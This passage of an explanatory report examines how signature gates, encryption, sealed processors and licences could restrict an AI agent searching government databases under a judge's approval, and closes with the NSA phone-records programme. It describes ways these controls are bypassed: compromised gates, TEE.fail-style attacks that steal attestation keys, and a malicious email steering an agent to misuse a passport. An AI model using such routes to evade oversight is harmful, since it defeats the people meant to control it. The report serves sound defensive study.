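Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández clearly state that a valid proof in their method shows that a stated request satisfies the policy, but not that the system then carries out that request. An ordinary signature doesn't show this either. If the gate approves a query and passes it to another program, that program may send the database something else. An engineer could also keep the border search's name but change it to return everyone who travelled on the same flight.

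The best available answer is for the gate to run the query itself, as in the trace, and to be the only program with a login to the databases. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sets the design rule that only the component that carries out an action holds the credentials for it. If the rule holds, the log contains every action, because no other component could have acted. The paper counts the chance that an installation breaks the paper's assumptions separately from the strength of the cryptography. In a government data centre, that chance matters more than the cryptography does, because an administrator can create a second login in minutes.

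The approval can include a hash of each search program, so that the gate refuses any program that has changed since the judge signed. But a routine update to the border search program would then cancel every open approval that includes its hash.

The judge may withdraw her approval an hour after giving it because she has learned that person 4471 is a lawyer. Mandato refuses all calls when its list of withdrawn mandates is older than a set limit. With a limit of 15 minutes, a withdrawn approval could stay usable for up to that long. A shorter limit reduces that risk, but then even a brief network failure would stop every lawful search.

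### Tasks that nobody can spell out in advance

The agency also wants to know whom the woman contacted. If her call records contain 40 telephone numbers, the agent needs 40 searches in the database of registered addresses to find the names. Nobody could have listed these people when the judge signed the approval. Mandato's tests cover only the details of one of the agent's calls at a time, so they cannot express the rule "any number that appears in her call records". The judge can allow address searches about anybody, or she can wait for the 40 numbers and sign a second approval.

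Opening the database is risky because queries that look harmless one at a time may be harmful in total. If the approval also lets the agent search the call records of the woman's 40 contacts, and each of them called 40 others, that search could reach up to 1,600 people. A quota of 40 people would stop the agent before that step only if the gate counts people across the whole task. Prakash's tokens set a spending limit but leave the surrounding software to track how much the holder has already spent. Racioppi lists how to combine quotas with delegation as an open design question, since several agents may be drawing on the same quota.

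*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a more flexible way to limit a whole task. The parties write down conditions that must hold throughout, and the agent must attach to each call a proof that they will still hold afterwards. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before the call runs. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a family's trip may choose the number and size of the payments, but it may commit at most 2,000 euros in total and may send a passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email leads the agent to try sending the passport elsewhere, it cannot produce a valid proof, so the Airlock blocks the call. A judge could use the same method to allow address searches only for numbers in the woman's call records, and for no more than 40 people.

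Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold whatever the agent does, provided the Airlock works correctly and the parties have accurately described what each tool can do. Writing those descriptions for government databases would be a large job. A judge would also depend on someone to translate her order into a formal language she probably can't read. Some conditions, such as "relevant to the investigation", can't be translated at all. For these, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose answer counts as true. If a warrant relied on such a model, the model would make part of the judge's decision.

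The judge could instead approve each query separately. At two minutes each, 200 queries would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that approving each action defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. Among the failures of systems with several agents, Reid and colleagues list oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. A judge facing 200 near-identical requests may stop reading them.

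Approval in stages looks like the best compromise for surveillance. The judge signs once for the woman's own records and again for the 40 numbers, after seeing how the agency got them. The agency has to wait between stages, but the judge signs twice instead of 200 times and still decides each time the search reaches new people.

### Results that outlast the approval

Once the gate has returned the records, the agent can store them. If another official asks about the woman's movements a week later, after the approval has expired, the agent may answer from memory. It sends no database query, so the gate has nothing to check.

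The agency could start a new copy of the agent for each approval and delete the copy and its files at the end. But the agent then couldn't notice links between cases, which may be one reason the agency uses it. A stricter method would be for the gate to keep the call records and answer only certain questions, such as whether two numbers were in contact. This is similar to the travel example, where the Airlock holds the passport and the agent can ask a tool to send it but never sees its contents. With this method, the agent could miss a pattern that none of the permitted questions covers.

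Neither method controls how the final report is used. An official has to be able to read it, and can then copy it into another file or repeat its contents to a colleague. Law and inspections have to limit such reuse, because the signature controls only access to the databases.

### A valid approval for a bad search

A search can pass every check and still be wrong. Racioppi accepts that a mandate limits an agent's authority but doesn't improve anyone's judgment. Similarly, Gabbay points out that a proof shows that a request satisfies the written policy, but not that the policy is the right one.

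The terms the machine enforces may not match the judge's order. She may intend to allow access only to calls between one suspect and two others, while the file the agency drafted covers all of that suspect's calls. Her own device should therefore generate a plain description from the exact terms the gate will enforce, although an attacker who controls the device could falsify that description. A misleading application is harder to detect than such a mismatch. The official's signature on the application helps a later investigation, but it doesn't help the person whose records the agency has already searched.

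Narrow approvals limit the damage from either error. A mistaken approval that covers three databases for two days exposes much less than one that lasts a year. But narrow approvals also mean more applications, so the judge gives each one less attention.

### What the prototypes have not tested

Speed is no obstacle to building a gate of this kind. Prakash's Rust and Python programs also accept and refuse the same tokens, so an approving authority and an agency could use separately written software. Describing the databases and the permitted searches exactly is harder, and the measurements do not cover that work.

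The measurements also depend on the gate working correctly. Prakash notes that a dishonest verifier could skip the signature check, and his protocol relies on testing and sound software to prevent this. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández exclude a compromised gateway from their threat model. They observe that an attacker who controlled the gateway still couldn't forge a proof. However, an agency that controls its own gate could let the agent act without one.

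Racioppi considers an operator who tampers with the system. Each entry in Mandato's log contains a hash of the one before, and an outside service regularly timestamps a summary of recent entries. If the agency later alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match the summary. The agency could still remove an entry before the next timestamp, and the log can't prevent an unapproved search. Ciliberto and colleagues go further by having both parties use remote attestation to verify the Airlock's software before they sign. In remote attestation, a device supplies signed evidence of the software it is running, so the protection depends on the hardware that produces the evidence.

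A test of whether the gate's owner could bypass it undetected would give an attacking team administrator rights over the databases, the network and the gate. To succeed, the team would have to complete one unapproved search and leave no trace that an outside inspector could find. Prakash's 600 attacks all came from outside the gate, so they did not test this.

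## Encryption schemes that keep data closed until a judge approves

With key withholding, an administrator who bypasses the gate finds only encrypted records. Cryptographers have studied this approach mainly for surveillance warrants, especially after Edward Snowden disclosed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records in 2013. They usually assumed that a telephone company holds the data and a government agency wants it. *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, a draft working paper by Lear (2025), notes that researchers have proposed a number of mechanisms for lawful interception that nobody has used.

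### A key for one person's records

In 2014 the White House planned to leave phone records with phone companies and require the National Security Agency to get a warrant to read them. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh responded with a design involving a company that holds records, an investigator and a court. Felten describes it in *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a summary for CITP, a Princeton University policy centre. When the court approves a search, it publishes a sealed order that hides the target's name and prevents the court from changing it later. The investigator can read a record only if a valid order covers it and the court has published the sealed version. The company need not learn which records the investigator reads. Felten reports that the protocol ran reasonably fast in experiments, even for data sets covering a whole country.

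Identity-based encryption is one way to give an agent a key to one person's records. *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Garrison, Shull and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the techniques proposed for protecting data on computers that the data's owner does not trust. The judge creates a master public key and a master secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a record to a label, which can be any text, such as "4471, border, 12 September". Only the master secret can produce the key for that label, and this key opens only the records encrypted to it. In the best-known scheme, the key for a label is also a signature on the label, so the judge would approve the search and unlock the records in one step. A panel of commissioners can split the master secret into shares, as it would a signing key.

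Venema, Faz-Hernández and colleagues implemented a related storage system called Portunus at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare to control where the company may use its customers' keys. They wanted to avoid asking a central service for permission each time, because that adds delay and stops working when the service fails.

### The four databases in encrypted form

In the running example, each camera, border desk and call-record system would encrypt every new entry to a label naming the database, the person and the day. The machines need only the master public key, so they can add records but not read old ones. To open one person's records in three databases for 30 days, the judge releases 90 keys. If the AI agent then finds an old backup or an administrator's password, it still can't read the brother's records. With monthly labels, the judge would release only three keys but couldn't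 narrow the search to ten days.

Anyone who can read the label "4471, border, 12 September" knows that the woman crossed the border that day, even without decrypting the entry. Some identity-based schemes hide the label, but then the agent has to try its keys on every entry. If the dates stay visible and each attempt takes a millisecond, 100 million border entries would take about 28 hours on one processor core, or 17 minutes on 100 cores. Cameras record number plates, not people, so the agency needs a table that links the two. If the agency controls this table, it can list the brother's car as the woman's and use her keys to decrypt his records.

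Encryption restricts the agency only if it has no readable copy of the records. Copies may survive in backups, error logs, exported spreadsheets or the training data of an AI model, and no calculation can prove that none exist. The scheme is therefore more credible if a separate body collects the data and gives the searching agency only encrypted entries. An inspector must also check that the machines use the judge's public key, because an agency that substituted its own could read everything. One test is to enter a record of a fictitious border crossing and confirm that a key from the judge decrypts it.

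### Searching for someone whose name nobody knows

Keys for named people are useless when the police don't know whom they are looking for. In the case of the High Country Bandits, a group of bank robbers, the FBI obtained about 150,000 phone numbers from mobile masts near three robbed banks. Only one phone had been near all three at the right times. Its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people.

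Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, show how several agencies could find that phone without reading the other numbers:

1. A repository stores each phone number encrypted under the public keys of all the agencies. The cipher, ElGamal, mixes in a new random number each time, so two entries for the same phone look unrelated.
2. The agencies agree on which sets to compare, and each creates a temporary key for this one search.
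3. The first agency removes its own ElGamal layer from every entry, adds a layer with its temporary key and passes the entries on. The other agencies' layers still hide the phone numbers. Each agency does the same in turn.
4. At the end only the temporary layers remain. Their cipher, Pohlig–Hellman, uses no randomness, so entries for the same phone are now identical. The agencies can find the matches without seeing a single phone number.
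5. The agencies remove the temporary layers from the matches only. If there are too many matches, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read them.

A small example shows why the entries become identical. Suppose two agencies have secret keys 3 and 4, all arithmetic is modulo 23, and the number 3 stands for the robber's phone. The joint public key is 2^(3 + 4) = 13. To encrypt the phone, the repository picks a random number r and stores the pair 2^r and 3 · 13^r. With r = 2 at the first bank and r = 5 at the second, the pairs are (4, 1) and (9, 12).

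The first agency divides the second number in each pair by the first number cubed, because its key is 3. It then squares both numbers, because its temporary key is 2, which gives (16, 12) and (12, 2). The second agency does the same with key 4 and temporary key 3. The second number is now 16 in both pairs, so the agencies see a match. A phone represented by 4 would have produced 2 instead. The agencies then undo the powers from their temporary keys, which turns 16 back into 3.

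Segal and colleagues' program took 10.5 minutes with three servers and 150,000 entries, compared with 116.2 minutes for an earlier version. The agencies learn the number of matches before they learn any names. A judge who took part could therefore stop a search that would expose 400 people instead of one, even though she could not have known the number when she signed the approval.

The guarantee holds only if everyone follows the protocol and the agencies don't all collude. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one from each branch of government. Three departments under the same minister would give much weaker protection. A dishonest participant might also insert a false entry to incriminate somebody, and the researchers leave protection against that for future work.

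### Following a chain of calls

The same researchers address the problem of the woman's 40 contacts, whom nobody could list in advance. Their warrant contains a starting phone number, a maximum distance and a limit on how many contacts a phone may have before the search stops following its calls. Without this limit, a popular pizzeria would connect the suspect to everybody who had ordered from it. The design combines a signature check with key withholding. The telephone companies answer only requests signed by every agency, and they return phone numbers encrypted under all the agencies' keys.

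A search to distance two would return at most 1,641 encrypted numbers: her own, those of her 40 contacts, and those of up to 1,600 people the contacts called. The agencies would then compare these with another set, such as the numbers of phones near a crime scene, and read only the matches.

Segal and colleagues tested their protocol on the connections among 1.6 million members of a Slovak social network, divided among four simulated telephone companies. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds. But the protocol depends on companies refusing unsigned requests, and the running example has no such companies.

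### Proof that a secret search had an order

Encryption can also help outsiders check secret searches afterwards. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system meant to make such behaviour visible while keeping investigations secret. Its main component is a ledger, a public list that participants can add entries to but nobody can delete entries from.

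When a judge approves surveillance, she posts a commitment, which is a hash of her order combined with a long random number. The hash reveals nothing about the order, but she can later publish the order and the random number to prove what she signed. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the request concerns the same account as the judge's order. If naming the order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. Making a proof took a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second.

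The courts can also publish joint statistics without revealing their own figures to each other. Each judge splits her number of orders into twelve shares and sends one to each regional appeal court, and the twelve courts calculate the total together. For 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number of orders was much slower. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) uses similar tools to let the public verify that secret records comply with secret rules.

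Frankle and colleagues' system does not stop an unapproved search. It relies on the agency and the company to report each other's missing entries, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the two could collude and post nothing. To catch this, a trial judge would have to ask for the entries before accepting the evidence. In the running example, no company could report the agency, and intelligence searches may never lead to a trial.

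Even a judge's digital signature would be a large change for American courts. *WarrInt*, a 2026 study of forged warrants by Ukani, Greer and colleagues, points out that a US search warrant has no built-in way to show that nobody has altered it. In September 2023, the phone company Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a forged warrant. The researchers' prototype detected every attempted forgery in the study's tests, but it had to work around court routines that would break an ordinary digital signature. Clerks add stamps and case numbers after the judge has signed, and many documents are printed and scanned. For an AI system, the judge should therefore sign a separate file that clerks do not alter.

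### Opening the data only after publication

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a scheme in which the police can decrypt messages only after a judge has approved a warrant and the police have activated it. To activate the warrant, the police must publish some agreed information about it and a proof that it complies with a general policy, such as a yearly limit on targets. They cannot avoid publication even if the judge cooperates with them. A separate rule determines which messages the warrant covers. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk describes the aim as making the master key mathematically unusable without a compliant warrant and an audit trail.

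For future messages, the three researchers show how to do this with known methods. The police post their warrant in a hidden form on a public ledger. Every sender's software fetches the latest post and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can open their copy only if the warrant covers that message, and otherwise the copy reveals nothing.

Past messages are much harder to handle because the sender encrypted them before anyone sought a warrant. Green and colleagues use extractable witness encryption, which requires proof of a certain fact to decrypt a message. Here, the proof must show that the police have a valid warrant and have published the required information. Experts doubt that a general version of this encryption can exist. The researchers prove that any system meeting their requirements for past messages would yield some form of it.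 They conclude that access to old messages may be inherently open to abuse, and they don't propose either construction for real use.

The search in the running example also concerns the past, because the judge approves it in October and the records are from September. Identity-based encryption avoids the difficulty by trusting the judge with a master secret. But Green and colleagues warn that someone who steals a decryption key can use it without leaving a trace. A thief with the master secret and a copy of the encrypted border database could read all of it on their own computer. A thief with a stolen signing key has to present a forged approval to the gate, where the log will record it. Key withholding therefore protects better against the agency, but a signature check makes theft of the judge's key easier to notice.

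In his doctoral thesis, Kaptchuk (2020) examined a compromise in which a program runs only if a public ledger contains a certain entry. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. It could hold the master secret and release a key only after the entry appears on the ledger. The protection would then depend on the processor.

### Making every search laborious

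Most of these schemes fail if the judge approves every request. In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) propose a design for locked phones that makes each search laborious. Every phone secretly chooses other phones at random as its "access delegates". To open a seized phone, the police need a group of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil-rights organisations, to reveal which delegates it chose. Officers must then find those phones and ask their owners to take part. The custodians can approve a request but can't unlock the seized phone themselves.

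The design assumes that at least one custodian refuses to break the rules, that the manufacturer doesn't sabotage the phones, and that a protected chip in each phone resists tampering. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler accept that it may not work in a totalitarian state.

AI agents make this idea more relevant because they let an agency search for more people without adding staff. A national database could require a randomly chosen citizen's signature for each new target, although this might delay urgent searches by days. Other researchers have instead proposed making each message cost between $1,000 and $1 million in computing to decrypt. Green and colleagues doubt that the police would tolerate such barriers, and Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler point out that a rich agency could increase its budget.

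### The case against exceptional access

Exceptional access means a guaranteed way for the government to read people's encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other security experts, including Matthew Green, argued that it would make everybody less secure. It would require someone to keep keys that good messaging software deletes after use. It would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. The stored keys would also attract criminals and foreign spies.

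The deleted keys matter less when the data already belongs to the state. A private message is safe because only the sender and the recipient can read it, so a government key makes it less safe. The agency in the running example can already read all four databases, so giving the key to a judge reduces the agency's access. The judge could also create a new master secret each year and destroy each one when the law requires the agency to delete that year's records. Every encrypted copy of those records, including any in forgotten backups, would then become unreadable.

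Green and colleagues also note that determined criminals can get around exceptional access by encrypting their messages with their own software. Travellers can't encrypt a border officer's entry about them in a state database, but the agency has a reason to evade the encryption by keeping a readable copy.

The stored keys remain a serious problem because the master secret opens the whole population's records. Splitting the secret among commissioners and using a different one for each database both help. Encryption also can't protect people from a state that abuses lawful warrants. In a comment on CITP's page, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman objected that once a state labels a journalist's source a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant to search the database.

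Complexity is also a risk here, but a flaw could lock the government out of its own border records rather than expose private conversations, as it can in a messaging system. If the commissioners lost too many of their key shares, the records would become permanently unreadable. That gives the agency a reasonable case for asking for a readable backup, which would let it bypass the commissioners.

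## Chips and sealed processors that refuse unapproved work

On an ordinary server, an administrator can edit the gate, alter it in memory while it runs, or make the operating system report that a bad signature is valid. Hardware can remove some of this power. A chip with Secure Boot runs firmware, its lowest layer of software, only if the manufacturer has signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four places to put rules for AI chips: ordinary software, firmware, an added component, or the chip's own circuits. The rules become harder to remove in roughly that order, but also take longer to deploy.

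### What an agency can buy now

Intel and AMD already sell server processors with trusted execution environments, called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively. Both protect virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a server. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's operating system never receives, so an administrator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.

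Nvidia has extended this protection to AI accelerators, the chips that run large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between accelerators, so a model too large for one accelerator can now run inside the protected area. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of no public details about encryption on those links.

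For remote attestation, the hardware hashes the software loaded when the virtual machine starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. In the running example, the judge's office could use this evidence to decide where to send its decryption keys:

1. The judge's technical staff inspect the gate's source code and record the hash of the finished program.
2. On 5 October, the agency starts the gate in a protected virtual machine. The agency has the AI model and the records only in encrypted form.
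3. The judge's key server sends a new random number. The hardware returns signed reports containing that number, the hash of the loaded software and a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
4. The key server checks the manufacturers' signatures, compares the hash with the recorded one and verifies the signed approval for person 4471.
5. It encrypts the model's key and the 90 keys for the woman's records with the virtual machine's public key, so that only this virtual machine can open them.
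6. The gate decrypts the model and runs the permitted searches. At 10:00 on 7 October it deletes the keys.

If an engineer removes the gate's check on names, the hash changes and the key server sends nothing. This safeguard addresses the compromised gateway that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández excluded from their threat model. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the judge's staff overlook a flaw in the gate, the flawed program will still pass attestation. Step 6 also needs a clock that the agency can't turn back.

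Withholding the model's key restricts the agency less than withholding the keys to the records. A trusted execution environment doesn't stop the agency from running other software elsewhere, and the agency may not need this particular model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how organisations without specialised chips can download smaller models and run them on conventional servers. One of these free models might search the border records well enough, but the agency would still need the judge's keys to read them.

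### When the operator can open the server

These products protect against only some of what a server's operator could do. AMD's design assumes that the operator may misuse the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, but that whoever physically hosts the hardware will not attack the chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the same company usually fills both roles in a commercial cloud. A bank renting servers may accept this risk, since a cloud company caught tampering would lose its customers. In the running example, however, the host is the agency that the lock is supposed to restrain.

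Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) reports that two groups used physical attacks to defeat these protections that year, with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, and researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, which also works on servers with newer memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

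Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get both, but a government agency has both once it installs the server.

With a stolen attestation key, an unprotected computer can pass as a protected one. The researchers also used such keys to run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protection. In the running example, the judge's server would accept false reports at step 3 and send its keys to a machine the agency can read freely.

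How much the agency gains from a successful attack depends on what the judge sends. With the 90 keys, it could read the woman's approved records outside the gate and ignore the limit on queries, but her brother's records would stay encrypted. If, to save time, the judge's office had instead put the master secret inside a protected machine at the agency, a single successful attack would let the agency decrypt every record in the database. The master secret therefore belongs in the judge's own hardware security module.

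SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. According to Keysight, the threat models for such products have always excluded physical attacks. Buyers could easily have expected more protection, since SecurityWeek describes the products as designed to resist even malicious insiders. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest properties of large AI models, also excludes physical attacks from its scope.

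*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real repair requires changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so a software update is not enough. It adds that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better. That helps a government lock only if the guards don't work for the agency. A court could keep the servers in a building it controls, but the agency would then depend on the court's staff for repairs and electricity.

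Controlling the building doesn't fully protect the processors inside it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

### Chips designed to distrust their owner

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, hardware designed from the start on the assumption that its owner may attack it. Its main purpose is to let rival states verify and enforce agreements about AI without revealing their secrets to each other. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work.

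The design places a small computer, the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip or group of chips. It checks what the chip is doing against a set of rules and can block work that breaks them. The processor's design should be public, so that outsiders can compare manufactured samples with the plans. Petrie and Aarne recommend making it an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. A monitor beside that path could report a forbidden task but not block it, and an attacker might feed it false readings.

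The interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure, which takes computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt each byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Encrypting this traffic would therefore take 900 × 10^9 · 75 / (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's own memory would take about 11 per cent, so putting the interlock further out uses less computing power. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, which other companies could replace without redesigning the AI chip.

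A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. In one version, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls, and sensors detect any cutting or drilling through it. The enclosure then erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip, for example with a voltage surge. A battery keeps the sensors working if the owner disconnects the power. Designers of nuclear weapons have used tamper protection for a similar purpose.

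AI chips are harder to enclose than the small security modules that banks use. A current Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls to cool it. The chips also need repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. A single enclosure for many chips is quicker to design, but one failed chip may force somebody to open it.

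Petrie and Aarne found four security modules on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for such devices, and no public report of anyone breaking one. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. A cheaper enclosure would only reveal tampering afterwards, using seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear material. In the running example, the judge would learn from a broken seal that somebody had opened the server, but the agency might already have read the records by then.

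### Licences that run out

A chip must also stop working when it loses permission. Under offline licensing, it stops unless it receives a fresh signed licence, so the judge's office can shut it off by withholding a renewal. The agency can't prevent this by disconnecting a cable, as it could if the office had to send a stop signal. Petrie and colleagues call withholding a renewal the only reliable remote off-switch.

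The licence can name one chip, a period of use and the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. The guarantee processor checks the signature and measures the time with a protected clock or by counting the chip's working cycles. The weakness of a cycle counter is that an owner could leave the chip idle and save permitted use for later.

An official can deliver the licence by any route, including a memory stick. A secret network could also receive it through a data diode, a one-way data link, so nothing leaks out to the court.

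A short licence gives the judge more control but creates more work. With three-month licences, an agency that loses the judge's trust may keep working for up to three months. If the agency has 500 chips, the office signs five or six licences on an average day. Two-day licences, which match the approval in the running example, would require 250 a day. The office would probably automate the signing, and then nobody would decide on each licence.

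In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan to halt the training of dangerously powerful models worldwide. They acknowledge that some of their proposed mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

Licences suit large training runs better than individual searches. An AI chip mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers, and this looks much the same whichever person the agent is searching for. Petrie and colleagues accept that a device can't determine how people will use its results. A chip can enforce permission to run a certain model until a set date, but the gate must still check the name in each query. The guarantee processor could help by refusing to start the chip unless the server has loaded the approved gate.

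### A court instead of a group of states

The flexHEG rules can change after the chips leave the factory. Authorised signers each sign a hash of the new firmware, and the guarantee processor installs the firmware after counting enough valid signatures from different signers. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for this uses separate signatures, not one threshold signature. An update can also replace the list of signers, so a quorum that signs a careless update might permanently hand over control.

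*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which the signers are mainly states. A state would rarely help a rival exempt itself from the rules, because that would threaten its own security. A court, an audit office and a data-protection commission in one country have no such rivalry, and one statute could replace all three or order them to sign. The same government may also have legal power over the company that designs the chip, so the chip must reject any rule change signed only by the manufacturer.

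Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could abuse a power to license individual users' chips. With a lock on a government agency, a court would license the state instead, but the technical problem is harder. For domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne imagine a company that can trust only a few employees with a secret attempt to cheat, because others might report it. They think existing trusted execution environments may be good enough in that case. A state cheating on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, or thousands if it broke the treaty openly. An intelligence agency trying to evade a court's lock would have a state's skills, and the court would have no rival intelligence services looking for signs of cheating on its behalf.

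The court would have some advantages over a group of states. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in every thousand, which would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If an agency needed only ten compromised devices, the chance of catching them would fall to 1 per cent. A court with authority over a few hundred chips in one building could inspect the seals on all of them.

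The suggestion that two hostile blocs build the enclosures for each other's chips could also be adapted for use within one country. The court, rather than the agency, could choose and pay the supplier of the enclosures. The supplier would then have a reason to make them hard to open, if the court could hire people able to judge the work.

The court would also have to decide what happens when it can't issue a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, a short list of tasks that a chip may always perform. For the agency in the example, the list might include translating public documents. But nobody can reliably force an owner to update the baseline, so a loophole could remain for the life of the chip.

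### Development time and older chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer began in October 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and autumn 2034.

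Adding components to existing servers could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a separate project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit together easily. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor. Most of the remaining research is on automatically recognizing forbidden computations, which a lock that only checks a judge's signature could skip. That would leave 14 to 54 person-years of work before integration and testing. These are the designers' own rough estimates, and they don't include an enclosure that destroys the chip when opened.

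An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which may help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. But the prototype is much simpler than an interlock that can block the work.

Older chips are a bigger problem for this lock than the estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years suggests, because the estimate covers only how long a chip stays useful at the frontier of AI development, and looking up one woman's border crossings doesn't require a frontier system. Gomes cites a Stanford report which found that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. An agency could keep using its old servers for such searches long after AI companies had replaced theirs, or buy a second system without the lock.

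If the agency has no readable copy of the records, the judge can stop it from processing them on old chips. Her key server can refuse to send decryption keys to any machine that lacks the new hardware.

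## Two locks that governments have put on their own agencies

Chips built to resist their owners still exist mostly as designs. But the US government has for years used two locks on its own agencies, one on a database of telephone records and the other on nuclear weapons. Neither lock restrained an AI agent, but declassified documents show how staff misunderstood the rules and how the software left gaps. A former officer also says that everyone knew one secret code because it was eight zeros, though this is disputed.

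### A rule with no gate behind it

From May 2006 to November 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A report by NSA's inspector general describes the programme (NSA, 2016). Phone companies delivered new records every day. These showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not names or what people had said. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, which would normally have been enough for the court to refuse. It agreed because officials swore that the records were vital to national security, and because NSA accepted strict limits on searching them.

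An analyst could search the records only with a telephone number for which NSA had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning specific facts that linked the number to one of the terrorist groups in the court's order. The analyst could then follow calls up to three steps from that number. If everybody had 40 contacts, like the woman in the running example, one approved number would lead to as many as 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 others.

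The U.S. government's *Report of the United States* (2009) explains that NSA itself decided which numbers met the standard for approval under the orders that ran from May 2006 until early 2009. The agency's lawyers also had to review American numbers. For most of that time, no software reliably stopped an analyst who entered an unapproved number.

### Searches that nobody knew they were making

Every day, an NSA program compared incoming call records with an alert list of numbers that interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts, and reported any matches. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), dated 2 March, the judge noted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had approval that January. Yet since August 2006 NSA had told the court that every foreign number on the list met the standard. The agency lawyer who drafted the first of these reports had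 asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the claim.

The judge was Reggie Walton, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases. NSA told him that some of its staff had thought the rule applied only to records the agency had already archived. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". NSA decided when and where to archive the records, so under this reading it could have decided when the rule applied. An approval requirement for an AI agent would have the same gap if it covered the database but not the new records flowing into it.

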